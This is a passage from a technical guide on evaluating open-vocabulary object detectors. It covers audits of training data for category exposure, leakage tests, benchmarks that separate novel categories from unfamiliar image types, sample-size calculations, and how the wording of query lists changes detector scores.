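The sample in step 3 matters because many names have several meanings. Suppose a tester searches for "crane", meaning the machine, and finds 4,000 matching captions. The tester reads 200 of them at random and finds that 50 refer to the machine and 150 to the bird. The estimate is then 1,000 captions about machines, with a 95% range of roughly 760 to 1,240. Without the sample, the tester would have counted all 4,000 captions as exposure to the category, four times the estimate.

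Random sampling cannot establish that a category was never seen. If a tester looks through 3,000 random training pictures and finds no ladle, the share of pictures with ladles is probably below 3/3,000, or 0.1%. A collection of 400 million pictures, the size of CLIP's training set, could still contain up to 400,000 pictures of ladles at that rate. A more effective method is to compute image vectors for some photographs of ladles and look at the training pictures with the most similar vectors. This search finds ladles that fill much of the picture more reliably than ladles in the background, so finding none is better evidence that ladles were rarely seen than that they were never seen.

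The counts are also more useful than a yes-or-no answer. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often thousands of concepts appeared in the captions and pictures of several training collections. The performance of models trained on those collections rose roughly with the logarithm of the count, so going from 10 examples to 100 would help about as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000.

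A tester can sort the categories into bands by how many times they appear in the training data, such as none, 1 to 9, 10 to 99 and so on, and report a score for each band. If the score rises steadily with frequency, exposure during training probably explains much of the detector's success. If it hardly changes, the case for generalisation is stronger. Udandarao and colleagues studied tasks on whole images, not tasks that locate objects with boxes, so detection scores may rise with frequency at a different rate.

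### Near-duplicates and shared objects

Exact copies of an image are easy to find with a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents. A resized or cropped copy has a different checksum, so the tester also has to compare image vectors and inspect the closest pairs by eye. Two quite different photographs can still show the same physical object, which is easier to overlook.

Jahan, Esha and colleagues (2026), in *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?*, measured how much shared objects can matter. They photographed 172 discarded objects in Bangladesh, from potato peels to syringes, and kept 4,160 pictures in 23 categories. To record which pictures showed the same object, they automatically grouped photographs taken in sequence, using image features and border colours. They then checked the groups by eye and merged those that showed the same object in a new arrangement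 or on a new background.

A random split put pictures of 155 of the 172 objects in both the training and the test set. The comparison split kept all pictures of an object in the same set. The scores below are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each category and averages the results over categories.

| Model | Random division | Unseen objects | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, pre-trained | 100.0 | 98.8 | 1.2 |
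| MobileNetV3-L, pre-trained | 100.0 | 97.9 | 2.1 |
| Small custom network, from scratch | 96.9 | 81.4 | 15.4 |
| MobileNetV3-L, from scratch | 98.2 | 79.5 | 18.7 |

MobileNetV3-L did almost as well without pre-training as with it on the random division, but 18.4 points worse on unseen objects. None of the 30 waste studies that Jahan and colleagues reviewed divided its images by object.

Open-vocabulary detectors have far more pre-training than any of these networks, so the smaller differences are probably the better guide to them. However, the study tested classifiers that had labelled examples of every category, so it provides no direct evidence about novel ones. Its lesson that test results should be counted by object, not by picture, is easier to apply to them. Under that rule, photographs of three ladles from 50 angles each count as a test of three ladles. In the study, all 11 pre-trained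 models misclassified all seven pictures of one potato peel, which is one difficult object rather than seven separate failures. When Jahan and colleagues calculated the uncertainty by resampling objects instead of pictures, the 95% interval for ConvNeXt-T ran from 94.5 to 99.4.

### A leakage test for categories that resemble old ones

A demanding test will include novel categories that closely resemble base ones, and these are the easiest to get wrong. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found such a mistake while testing a method that flags unfamiliar documents. The method gives a document a higher unfamiliarity score the further it lies from a reference set of familiar ones. Balachandran measured success by AUROC, the probability that a random new document scores higher than a random familiar one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

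The supposedly new category was memos, but the model had trained on memos and the reference set contained them. The AUROC was 0.326, so memos looked more familiar than the familiar documents did. When Balachandran removed memos from the training data and the reference set and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

Balachandran turned this into a test that needs no retraining. It uses the model's feature vectors and two measurements:

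- A simple classifier, given labels, learns to separate the suspect category from the familiar ones. Its AUROC is at least 0.95.
- Two distance-based methods, without labels, try to flag the suspect category as unfamiliar. The better of the two has an AUROC below 0.65.

If both conditions hold, the category has probably leaked. A category that the model trained on tends to form a tidy cluster among the reference examples, so labels separate it almost perfectly, but it looks familiar without them. A new category that merely resembles old ones is usually harder to separate even with labels. In a test on newsgroup posts, one such category scored 0.882 with labels and at most 0.60 without.

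Balachandran tested the rule on 20 deliberate leaks and 32 clean cases with image classifiers. It caught 18 of the leaks and wrongly flagged one clean case. Both leaks it missed involved the category "cat", in two different networks. Comparing the distance-based score with and without the suspect category in the reference set worked better. The AUROC was between 0.25 and 0.78 with the category included and between 0.81 and 1.00 without it. The rule flagged none of the 20 cases once the category was removed.

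In those 20 comparisons, the model had trained on the suspect category both times, and only the reference set changed. A clean result therefore shows that the category is absent from the reference set, but not that it is new to the model. A tester with access to a detector's region vectors might use the method to discover that the boxes labelled "cup" include many mugs, but could not use it to show that CLIP had never trained on pictures of mugs. Balachandran worked with classifiers of images, text and documents, so the method would need testing on a detector that takes text queries.

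### When the training data are secret

Without access to the training data, outsiders cannot carry out most of the audit. They can send the developer a list of terms and test images and ask for counts, but they have to trust the answer. They can also choose things that did not exist when data collection ended, such as a product launched afterwards. Data collection has to have ended before the launch for every part of the system, including the helper models. The product also should not just be a new version of something old, because a detector that finds this year's telephone may only be recognising it as a telephone.

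If neither option is available, the tester can still report how well the detector finds the chosen objects, but should say that it is unknown whether the detector saw them in training. Keeping some of the test images off the web also helps, because developers may collect images posted there for training, and the next model would then have seen them.

### Building objects that nobody has photographed

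The most direct way to ensure that a category is new is to build the objects. Akl, Avendano Arbelaez and colleagues (2026) did this in *Show, Don't Tell*, a study of how robots can learn to recognise objects from a demonstration. They also measured how hard it is for people to describe a newly built object to an open-vocabulary detector.

Sixteen people worked through videos of 12 objects. Five were common objects (a toy cat, a drill, a mug, a screwdriver and a yellow truck), six were small assemblies from construction kits, and one was a 3D-printed part. Participants drew a tight box around each object in a video and typed a phrase describing it. They could not use phrases about position, such as "the object near the hand". The phrase went to two detectors, Grounding DINO and Detic (2022). A try succeeded if the most confident box from either detector had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the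 participant's box. Participants learned the result immediately and had up to five tries.

| Objects | Cases | Found on first try | Found within five tries | Average tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five common objects | 211 | 92.4% | 99.5% | 1.09 |
| Six kit-built objects | 249 | 20.6% | 57.0% | 3.25 |
| One 3D-printed part | 47 | 53.3% | 95.7% | 1.98 |

A case is one participant's work on one object in one video. In 43% of the cases with kit-built objects, all five phrases failed. Longer descriptions did not help. For these objects, failed phrases averaged 4.4 words and successful ones averaged 3.6. Comparisons such as "sled", "claw" and "shoe" tended to work better than literal descriptions of an object's parts and colours. Practice also helped little, with the success rate rising by about 2 percentage points between the first and second half of a participant's work.

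Some of the successes may have been luck. Each video contained four to six of the objects. If a detector picked one of five objects at random for each new phrase, it would be right 20% of the time on the first try and 67% of the time within five. The actual rates for kit-built objects were no better, at 20.6% and 57.0%. The comparison is rough, because detectors also put boxes on trays and hands, similar phrases tend to produce the same box, and participants had two detectors to help them. Still, the 57% is weak evidence that the detectors connected the phrases with the right objects. Luck cannot explain the 92.4% success rate on the first try for common objects.

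The comparison between common and kit-built objects is also confounded by naming. Unlike a mug, a new assembly of plates and bolts has neither a familiar shape nor a name, so the results don't show whether the detectors failed because the shape was new or because no phrase described it well. Akl and colleagues attribute the difficulty largely to the missing name. The printed part hardly fits the common group either, yet participants nearly always got a detector to find it, so unusual objects are not necessarily hard to detect. But that is only one object, and there were only six kit-built ones.

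A tester could separate the two explanations with a detector that accepts both phrases and example boxes, such as SAM 3. If the detector finds the assembly from an example but not from any phrase, the language was the obstacle. If it fails with both, the obstacle was probably the shape. SAM 3 is also much newer than Grounding DINO and Detic, and it might succeed more often with phrases.

Akl and colleagues tested one newer system, Rex-Omni, a general vision-language model built for detection in 2025. Given phrases written by ChatGPT, it had an F1 of 0.98 and an mAP of 0.06, both on a scale of 0 to 1, on robot-camera videos of the same 12 objects. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which here were 1.00 and 0.97. If F1 and mAP were calculated from the same matches, the mAP would also be close to 0.97, because precision would stay at 1 until the detector had found nearly everything.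 The F1 must therefore be based on a looser definition of a match. It may ignore whether a box has the right label, since Akl and colleagues write that Rex-Omni finds objects of the right general kind but confuses one with another.

F1 and AP measure different abilities, so they should not be presented as comparable. The mAP of 0.06 also needs careful interpretation. It is surprisingly low for a set in which five of the 12 objects were common ones that people could describe on the first try. Even the detector that Akl and colleagues trained on these objects reached only 0.10. The success rates from the study with 16 participants are easier to interpret than either number.

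### Defining novelty separately for each model

Luo and colleagues count a concept in a picture as new to a model if the model fails to recognise it there, so they do not need to know what the training data contained. Their benchmark, OODConceptBench, has 560 phrases in seven groups of 80, with images from web searches and image generators. The full set has 30,752 images and the harder set has 14,285.

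Luo and colleagues set each model's recognition threshold from each reference image's best match among 553 phrases. This makes the threshold strict, because a test image has to exceed it using only the match with its own phrase.

On the full set, recognition rates ranged from 1.3% to 79.8% across models. The averages over all 37 models also varied widely between groups:

| Group of phrases | Full set | Harder set |
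|---|---|---|
| Time-lagged (affected by change over time) | 42.9% | 30.9% |
| Fine-grained or texture | 57.4% | 24.6% |
| Environmental shift | 67.5% | 42.6% |
| Viewpoint or scale | 67.5% | 47.2% |
| Cultural blind spots | 69.9% | 38.9% |
| Typographic conflict (written words contradict the picture) | 79.0% | 53.5% |
| Synthetic or fictional | 84.1% | 68.9% |

Several of these groups concern unusual pictures more than new concepts. A chair seen from an odd angle is harder to recognise, but it still belongs to a familiar category. The models did best on synthetic and fictional things, which few people can have photographed, so a low recognition rate is a poor substitute for counting how often the models have seen a category.

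The time-lagged group comes closest to testing exposure. On the full set, models from 2021 recognised 30.4% of its images and models from 2025 recognised 54.2%, the largest rise of any group. This is consistent with later models having trained on newer things. But those models also differ in design and training method, and recognition of synthetic and fictional things rose by almost as much, from 74.3% to 94.1%.

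A more serious problem is that Luo and colleagues chose the harder set's images with a version of CLIP that they also tested. They kept an image only if its similarity to its own phrase was below 0.3031, then tested that version with a recognition threshold of 0.2949. It could therefore recognize only images that scored between the two numbers, and its recognition rate fell from 60.5% on the full set to 15.0% on the harder one. The five models from 2021, all versions of OpenAI's CLIP, lost an average of 38.8 points between the two sets, while the models from 2025 lost 20.2. Some of the apparent progress on the harder set since 2021 therefore probably comes from how Luo and colleagues chose the images.

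The same choice may have concentrated labelling errors. Before filtering, Luo and colleagues removed damaged files but kept the usual noise of web searches, including images that may not match the search phrase. Images that don't show the concept tend to have low similarity to the phrase, and the last filter selects for low similarity. If a fifth of the harder set were mislabelled in this way, a model that made no mistakes would score 80%. The concepts in the harder set are also no more exotic than those in the other set. The median similarity between a phrase and the nearest of 1,000 everyday categories is 0.709 in one set and 0.710 in the other.

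OODConceptBench also matches phrases with whole images and has no bounding boxes. A model can exceed the threshold for a phrase because of the background, and a detector can fail on an object that CLIP recognises. For someone designing a detection test, the list of several hundred phrases is more useful than the recognition rates, because each phrase is a candidate category. The tester would still have to audit the categories for exposure and add images that a person has checked and boxed.

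## Choosing images so that two kinds of novelty can be told apart

Suppose a detector scores 60 AP on base categories in ordinary photographs and 25 AP on novel categories in pencil drawings. Both the categories and the type of picture changed, so either change could explain the 35-point drop. Testers often get results like these because people who need an unusual category often need it in unusual pictures. To find out which change caused the drop, a tester needs two more scores, one for novel categories in photographs and one for base categories in drawings.

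### The two-by-two design

Here are three invented detectors with the same first and last scores:

| Detector | Base, photographs | Novel, photographs | Base, drawings | Novel, drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 28 | 57 | 25 |
| Q | 60 | 57 | 28 | 25 |
| R | 60 | 45 | 48 | 25 |

P copes well with drawings but does badly on new categories even in photographs, so training it on more drawings would hardly help. Q has the opposite problem. R loses something from each change:

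- Category drop: 60 − 45 = 15
- Image drop: 60 − 48 = 12
- Expected score if the two drops add: 60 − 15 − 12 = 33
- Remainder: 25 − 33 = −8

Statisticians call the remainder an interaction. A negative interaction means that each kind of novelty harms performance more when the other is present. This could happen if R recognises familiar objects by their outlines, which survive in a drawing, but new ones mostly by colour and texture, which are lost.

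The remainder depends on how the tester expects the drops to combine. R keeps 75% of its score when the categories are new and 80% when the pictures are drawings. If these proportions multiply, the expected score is 60 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 36, and the remainder is −11. The choice between adding the drops and multiplying the proportions matters most when scores are low. A detector that scores 60, 20 and 15 in the first three cells has an expected score of −25 if the drops add. Since a score can't be negative, its remainder would be positive whatever it scored in the fourth cell. The safest approach is to calculate both remainders and conclude that the two kinds of novelty aggravate each other only if both are clearly negative.

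### Benchmarks that change only the pictures

Most work on image shift has kept to base categories. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *COCO-O*, tested detectors on the 80 COCO categories in six kinds of picture: bad weather, paintings, handmade objects such as origami, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. They searched the web for combinations such as "cartoon + dog". These searches mostly returned a single dog in the middle of the picture, so they added more categories to each search, as in "cartoon + dog + car", to find busier scenes. They also controlled how many pictures came from each combination to keep the categories balanced. The final dataset has 6,782 images with 26,624 boxes.

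Faster R-CNN, a standard detector with a fixed list of categories, scored 37.4 AP on COCO but averaged 16.4 on the new pictures, including 25.1 on those showing bad weather and 9.8 on sketches. It had trained on boxes for every category, so the drop came from the change in images rather than from new categories.

Mao and colleagues also wanted to compare detectors that start from different levels. They fitted a line to the scores of 11 older detectors and found that each extra point on COCO brought about 0.45 points on COCO-O. They then defined effective robustness as the distance from this trend:

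effective robustness = AP on COCO-O − 0.45 × AP on COCO

A detector with 40 AP on COCO should score 18 on COCO-O, so one that scores 25 has an effective robustness of 7. Effective robustness is low for a detector that does badly on both sets. For example, a detector that scores 3 on each gets only 1.65.

A year later, in *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors*, Chhipa, De and colleagues (2024) used the same pictures to test three detectors that accept typed names. OWL-ViT, the predecessor of OWLv2, fell from 26.4 on COCO to 16.0 on COCO-O, YOLO-World from 39.3 to 23.4, and Grounding DINO only from 48.4 to 41.5. The last comparison is unreliable because Chhipa and colleagues listed only the categories present in each image, which removes many chances for error, but took Grounding DINO's COCO score from its own paper.

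Their tests on artificially damaged photographs also suggest that this baseline does not fit their set-up. Grounding DINO scored 26.1 on slightly brightened photographs and 24.9 on the most heavily brightened ones. The mildest brightening is unlikely to have lowered the score by 22 points if the next four levels together lowered it by only 1.2.

Chhipa and colleagues also used 1,127 photographs with altered backgrounds. The objects stay the same, so a change in their size or pose cannot explain a drop in score. YOLO-World's score fell from 49.8 to 28.4 when the backgrounds had new textures.

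These results are now mainly of historical interest. Carion and colleagues report that SAM 3 scores 56.4 on COCO and 55.7 on COCO-O, so it has almost no image drop. They also trained versions of SAM 3 with different image encoders. Three of these versions used the same text encoder and scored 39.6, 31.9 and 22.0 on COCO-O. The best of the three used Perception Encoder, which was trained on 5.4 billion captioned images and is the image encoder in the finished system.

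A collection of that size almost certainly contains many cartoons and sketches. Mao and colleagues had already warned that large models might do well on COCO-O because they had trained on similar pictures. A sketch of a dog may be no more novel to SAM 3 than a photograph of one, so a tester needs to check whether the model has trained on similar kinds of pictures as well as on the categories.

### A benchmark that fills all four cells

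*ODOV*, by Zhang, Han and colleagues, tests detectors on both new categories and new kinds of image. Its benchmark, OD-LVIS, builds on the LVIS validation set and keeps its categories, again counting the rare ones as novel. It has 46,949 images in nine artistic styles, such as watercolour and pencil sketch, and six imaging conditions, such as rain, blur and low resolution.

The scores that Zhang and colleagues published for the same detectors on ordinary LVIS photographs complete the table. They report frequent and common base categories separately, so the base scores below are averages of the two groups, weighted by the number of categories in each. F-ViT is an alignment-based detector built on a CLIP-type encoder. RKDWTF is an older system that also trained on pictures labelled with category names but no boxes.

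| Detector | Base, ordinary | Novel, ordinary | Base, shifted | Novel, shifted | Remainder if drops add | Remainder if proportions multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-ViT (large DeCLIP encoder) | 35.8 | 37.2 | 22.3 | 21.4 | −2.3 | −1.8 |
| OV-DQUO (large encoder) | 32.5 | 39.5 | 18.6 | 21.2 | −4.4 | −1.4 |
| RKDWTF (strongest version) | 26.9 | 21.1 | 15.0 | 11.9 | +2.7 | +0.1 |

In ordinary photographs, F-ViT and OV-DQUO do better on novel categories than on base ones. On the shifted pictures, their scores fall by about 14 points on base categories and 16 to 18 points on novel ones. Unfamiliar pictures are a much bigger problem for these two detectors on this benchmark than categories without boxes.

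That doesn't mean new categories are easy in general. The rare LVIS categories are different objects from the base ones and may be easier to recognise for other reasons. The encoders also probably learned many of their names from captions. The remainders are small, too. RKDWTF's remainder is positive if we assume the drops add and almost zero if we assume the proportions multiply, so it is weak evidence about whether the two kinds of novelty interact. The negative remainders for the other two detectors are more consistent, but each rare category has few examples, and a difference of one or two points could be due to chance.

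An average over 15 kinds of image can also hide large differences between them. Zhang and colleagues tested a smaller F-ViT that scored 26.5 on the original photographs. Its score fell to 24.5 with light haze and 20.7 with thicker haze, but to 13.7 with moderate noise and 12.3 with heavier noise. Testers who report one score for "shifted images" should therefore also report the score for each kind.

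The four cells also help in judging remedies. Zhang and colleagues built a detector, DVtor, that adjusts each category's text vector to the style of the image. On novel categories, it scored 1.8 points higher than F-ViT in both shifted pictures and ordinary photographs. Without the result for ordinary photographs, the whole gain would have looked like better handling of unfamiliar styles. On frequent base categories, the gain was somewhat larger in shifted pictures (1.9 points) than in ordinary photographs (1.1 points).

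### Everyday datasets and specialised ones

Other benchmarks collect datasets that people made for practical purposes. ODinW13 combines 13 of them, with objects such as rabbits, mushrooms, packages and potholes. Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025) assembled *Roboflow100-VL*, a harder collection of 100 datasets with 564 classes and 164,149 images. They searched a public platform with more than 500,000 datasets, sorted the candidates by popularity, and removed those with common classes, watermarks or only one main object per image. They then spent 1,693 hours labelling, reviewing and preparing the data.

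Robicheaux and colleagues deliberately chose datasets that a detector can't solve from the class names alone. Some names are scientific terms, such as "steatosis", and some are acronyms, such as "MCP" for a joint in the finger. Others depend on context, like "block" and "set", which are actions in volleyball. The pictures include X-rays, thermal images and aerial views.

With only the original class names as queries, SAM 3 scored 61.0 on ODinW13 but 15.2 on Roboflow100-VL. Carion and colleagues raised the Roboflow100-VL score to 36.5 by training the model further on ten examples per class, and to 61.6 by training it on the full training sets. The last column below shows the score without examples divided by the score after full training, as a rough correction for how hard each dataset is.

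| Test set | No examples | Ten per class | Full training | No examples ÷ full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODinW13, all | 61.0 | 71.8 | 75.8 | 80% |
| Dogs and people in thermal images | 61.2 | 82.2 | 89.7 | 68% |
| Potholes | 29.3 | 45.4 | 58.6 | 50% |
| Roboflow100-VL, all | 15.2 | 36.5 | 61.6 | 25% |
| Aerial | 24.0 | 35.4 | 56.9 | 42% |
| Sports | 15.6 | 40.3 | 61.5 | 25% |
| Industrial | 9.0 | 40.4 | 68.4 | 13% |
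| Medical | 2.6 | 25.7 | 52.5 | 5% |

Carion and colleagues attribute the low score to specialised class names that SAM 3 was not designed to handle. The table partly supports this. Thermal images look nothing like ordinary photographs, but SAM 3 still reaches 68% of its fully trained score on them with simple queries such as "dog" or "person". It reaches only 25% on the sports datasets, whose pictures are probably closer to its training photographs but whose labels include actions such as "block". These results suggest that unfamiliar labels hurt SAM 3 more than unfamiliar pictures do, which is the opposite of the pattern for the older detectors on OD-LVIS.

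Broader training has helped on only one of the two collections. SAM 3 beats a small version of Grounding DINO by 11.3 points on ODinW13 but scores half a point lower on Roboflow100-VL.

The low score on Roboflow100-VL has at least three possible causes. The system may not have learned the term, the label may depend on an instruction that the name does not contain, or the pictures may be too unusual. Training on the ten examples does not show which cause is responsible, because the system can learn the term, the labelling rule and the look of X-rays all from one labelled X-ray of an MCP joint. It may also learn the annotators' habits, such as how much of the finger to include in the box.

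*DetPO* (Gare, Peri and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about the second cause. On 20 of the 100 datasets, SAM 3 scored 16.3. Gemini 3 Pro, a general model from Google, scored 21.9 with class names alone, 23.0 with written labelling instructions added, and 23.9 with example images added too. An open model, Qwen3-VL, rose from 10.7 to 11.9 with instructions, then fell to 9.8 with images. The small gains from instructions suggest that missing instructions are not the main obstacle, but they do not rule it out, because the models may also be bad at following instructions.

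Better descriptions helped more. Gare and colleagues had each model revise its class descriptions based on its mistakes on the ten training examples. These revisions, along with a second pass that rescored every box, raised Qwen3-VL's score from 11.9 to 21.6 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 23.8 to 26.4. The second pass improves the ranking of boxes already found, so only part of the gain can come from understanding the classes better. On medical images, Gemini 3 Pro still scored only 3.9.

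High scores are possible on these pictures. In a 2025 competition that Robicheaux and colleagues held on the same 20 datasets, the winning team scored 50.1 with ten examples per class, compared with 33.3 for Grounding DINO trained on the same number.

Published scores on ODinW13 also need to be checked for which classes the model was asked to find. Robicheaux and colleagues found that the developers of Qwen2.5-VL had reported a score of 43.1 after asking only for the classes present in each picture. When Robicheaux and colleagues asked for every class in the dataset, the score was 30.9. A tester who compared the 43.1 with a Roboflow100-VL score obtained by asking for every class would mistake a difference in the queries for an effect of novelty.

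Testers could separate the possible causes by adding the missing cells to one of the specialised datasets. For the X-rays of hands, they could ask for four things:

| | Photograph of a hand | X-ray of a hand |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday term | "finger" | "finger" |
| Specialised term | "MCP joint" | "MCP joint" |

If a detector finds fingers in X-rays but misses MCP joints in photographs, where they are visible as knuckles, the problem is the unfamiliar term. If it finds the joints in photographs but finds nothing in X-rays, the problem is the unfamiliar type of image.

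Another approach is to keep the same pictures and change only how finely the labels divide the objects. *WasteBench* (2026) does this for waste on conveyor belts, on the ground, in water and in aerial views. OWLv2 was the best open-vocabulary detector on every dataset, with an average AP50 of 42.4 for coarse categories and 19.3 for fine ones. The pictures cannot explain this 23.1-point drop, since they are the same in both cases. However, the drop doesn't measure only the effect of new words, because fine categories also have more look-alikes.

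### Holding a domain out of training

Carion and colleagues also trained SAM 3 without its "food and drink" domain, which consists of detailed food terms from a catalogue based on Wikidata. They withheld the same material from the AI checkers that help label SAM 3's data. The pictures for this domain come from a web collection that also supplied other domains, so the held-out test comes close to the cell for novel categories in familiar pictures.

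They then added the domain back to the training data in three forms. In the simplest, SAM 3 outlined objects using a broader name that it already handled well, and these outlines became training data for the narrower name. Outlines of "cheese", for example, could serve as examples of a particular cheese. In the second, AI checkers removed bad outlines and incomplete examples. In the third, people did the checking and added what was missing.

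The unchecked outlines helped a little, but the AI-checked ones helped much more and, with enough data, helped as much as the human-checked ones. This worked best when half of the training data still came from other domains. So a developer who finds a weakness in familiar pictures can repair much of it without new human labels, although the experiment does not test whether the method works for X-rays.

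A related comparison shows how much training on the food terms helped. Carion and colleagues trained a lighter version of SAM 3 on outside datasets, then added either machine-labelled or human-checked data. Only the human-checked data covered the food catalogue. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and combine the quality of the outlines with how well the model judges whether the named thing is present.

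| Training data | Ordinary phrases from captions | Detailed food terms |
|---|---|---|
| Outside datasets only | 21.5 | 20.5 |
| Plus machine-labelled data without the food catalogue | 34.5 | 30.1 |
| Plus human-checked data with the food catalogue | 40.3 | 53.3 |

Training on the human-checked data raised scores by 5.8 points more than training on the machine-labelled data for ordinary phrases, which both sets covered, and by 23.2 points more for food terms. The difference between these gains, 17.4 points, is a rough estimate of the benefit of having the food terms in the training labels. This estimate may be too high, because careful labels could matter more for detailed terms than for ordinary ones.

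Most of the loss on food came from recognition. Without the food catalogue, the correlation between the model's yes-or-no judgements of presence and the truth fell from 0.77 to 0.51. The score for the outlines alone fell less, from 68.9 to 59.6. This agrees with earlier evidence from ViLD that naming a new object is harder than drawing a box around it.

The experiment withheld only labelled outlines, and the encoder had already learned from billions of captioned images that must include a great deal of food. The experiment also kept the kind of picture the same. A developer could fill all four cells by the same method by training one copy of the system without a group of categories, another without a kind of picture, and a third without either, then giving all three the same test.

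### How to choose the images

The steps below assume that the tester has already chosen and audited the categories.

1. **Start from the pictures in which people will use the detector.** If they will search drone photographs of a forest floor, those are the unfamiliar pictures to test. Drone photographs differ from ordinary ones in viewpoint, object size and clutter, so a low score on them will need further tests to explain.
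2. **Check that the pictures are unfamiliar.** Search the training data for the same kind of picture, as in an exposure audit. If the data are secret, describe the pictures as different from ordinary photographs, not as new to the detector.
3. **Use the same categories in both kinds of picture.** Kitchen tools appear in photographs and drawings, so they can fill a whole row of the table. Some categories, such as lesions inside the liver, do not appear in ordinary photographs. In that case, at least add base categories in the unfamiliar pictures.
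4. **Match the base and novel groups.** They should be similar in object size, number of objects per picture, how often something hides them, and number of look-alikes. Pictures that contain objects from both groups are especially useful, because lighting and clutter are then the same for both.
5. **Combine altered copies with natural pictures.** Adding haze to a photograph leaves every object and box in place, so the comparison is clean. But as Mao and colleagues point out, such alterations cannot change an object's shape or pose, and they can leave artefacts. Natural drawings or X-rays are closer to real use but harder to match.
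6. **Keep the queries, labelling rules and scoring the same in all four cells.**
7. **Include a reference detector.** A detector trained with boxes for all four cells shows how hard each cell is when nothing is new. *WasteBench* uses a cheaper reference, which is a detector trained on the five other datasets in the benchmark. Like the open-vocabulary detectors, it has not trained on the dataset under test.

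The number of categories matters more than the number of pictures. Suppose the image drop varies from one category to another with a standard deviation of 15 points. With n base and n novel categories, each tested in both kinds of picture, the standard error of the remainder is

15 × √(2 / n)

With 17 categories in each group, the same number as in OV-COCO's novel group, the 95% range is about 10 points either side of the estimate, so Detector R's remainder of −8 could easily be due to chance. With 50 categories in each group, the range is about 6 points either side, which is narrow enough to distinguish −8 from zero. With 100, it is about 4 points either side.

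The category drop is harder to measure because it compares different categories. If AP varies between categories with a standard deviation of 20 points, using 50 categories per group gives the estimated drop a margin of error of about 8 points either way. That is precise enough to detect R's category drop of 15 points, but not a drop of 5.

Some of the variation between categories is sampling noise, because each category has few pictures. If the true image drops have a standard deviation of 12 points, and using 20 pictures of each category in each cell adds noise of 9 points, the total is the 15 points assumed above, since 12² + 9² = 15². With 50 categories per group, the standard error of the remainder is 3.0. Doubling the pictures per category lowers it to 2.7, but doubling the categories lowers it to 2.1 for about the same amount of labelling.

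A reasonable starting point is therefore 50 base and 50 novel categories, with at least 20 pictures per category of each kind, showing as many different objects as possible. That makes at least 1,000 combinations of category and picture per cell, or 4,000 in all. Fewer pictures are needed if many of them contain several of the categories. The standard deviations here are assumed, so a small pilot with about ten categories per group would help estimate them before the rest are labelled.

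## Wording the query and choosing what else to list

Benchmarks usually give a detector the dataset's whole category list, such as all 80 names for COCO. A person who wants to find bowls types "bowl" and perhaps one or two other names. Many detectors give different results for the same bowls depending on which list they receive. A tester therefore has to choose how to word each name and which other names to list beside it.

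### What a short list costs

In *The Cost of Omission*, Zhang and colleagues ran 11 detectors on 5,000 COCO images. They queried the detectors first with all 80 category names, then with only eight per image, chosen by a fixed rule that ignored the image's content. From the 80-name results, they discarded every box whose label was not among the image's eight, so both scores cover the same images and categories. The omission cost is the difference in AP50 between the two queries. The table shows six of the detectors, with ranks among all 11 in brackets and costs calculated from unrounded scores.

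| Detector | 80 names, all scored | 80 names, eight scored | Eight names | Omission cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMDet-L | 76.0 (1st) | 76.5 | 63.6 (4th) | 12.9 |
| Grounding DINO-B | 73.5 (2nd) | 75.4 | 72.4 (2nd) | 3.0 |
| WeDetect | 70.9 (3rd) | 73.2 | 73.1 (1st) | 0.2 |
| Grounding DINO-L | 69.1 (4th) | 72.0 | 55.8 (7th) | 16.2 |
| HDINO-T | 62.3 (6th) | 65.6 | 66.8 (3rd) | −1.2 |
| OWLv2 | 50.4 (8th) | 50.5 | 50.8 (8th) | −0.4 |

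LLMDet-L beats WeDetect by 5 points when the query contains the full list of names, but trails it by more than 9 when the query contains only eight. Someone who chose a detector from the usual benchmark scores could easily pick the wrong one for queries with few names.

WeDetect and OWLv2 compute their image features without the query, so a short list can hurt them only a little. Models that use the text earlier aren't always hurt either, as HDINO-T shows. Grounding DINO-B loses much less than the larger version, perhaps because it was trained on COCO boxes. If so, short lists would hurt novel categories more than base ones, but comparing two models is weak evidence for that.

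The drop generally shrinks as the list grows. For Grounding DINO-L, it is 19.4 points with one name, 12.0 with 16 and 5.8 with 40.

The loss from using a short list also depends on whether the named things are in the picture. In the main test they were mostly absent. Only 3,871 of the 36,335 labelled objects belonged to a queried category, less than one per image. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the names from a caption of each image, the loss fell to 0.1 points for Grounding DINO-L and 0.6 for LLMDet-L. Short lists are therefore a problem mainly for people who search many pictures for something that few of them contain.

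### How an unnamed vase becomes a bowl

In one COCO photograph, Grounding DINO-L reported a vase as a bowl, with a confidence of 0.294, because the query included "bowl" but not "vase". This can happen in three steps:

1. In cross-attention, the region around the vase takes up a weighted mixture of the query's words. The weights add up to 1, and "vase" gets much of the weight if it is in the query.
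2. If "vase" is missing, "bowl" and the other words get larger shares, and the region's vector moves towards "bowl".
3. The detector compares the altered vector with "bowl", and the score is now high enough to report.

In the earlier softmax example, removing "vase" changed only the competition between names at the last step. Here it changes the image features themselves.

For a single attention operation, let pⱼ be the weight on word j and uⱼ the vector that the word contributes. The output is A = Σ pⱼuⱼ. If a word with weight a and contribution u is removed and nothing else changes, the output changes by

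A_without − A = a / (1 − a) × (A − u)

The effect of this on the bowl score depends on each vector's dot product with g, the direction in which that score rises fastest. In an invented example, "vase" has weight 0.5, "bowl" 0.3 and the other words 0.2, and their dot products with g are −1, 2 and 0. The weighted total is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.1. Without "vase", the weights on "bowl" and the others become 0.6 and 0.4, and the total rises to 1.2. The formula gives the same increase, 0.5 / 0.5 × (0.1 + 1) = 1.1.

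A similar formula describes adding words to a short list:

A_with − A = m × (Ā − A)

Here m is the share of attention that the new words take and Ā is their average contribution. Putting "vase" back changes the total by 0.5 × (−1 − 1.2) = −1.1. A filler token that took the same share of attention but contributed 0 would change it by only −0.6. The effect of a name therefore depends on both its contribution and how much attention it gets.

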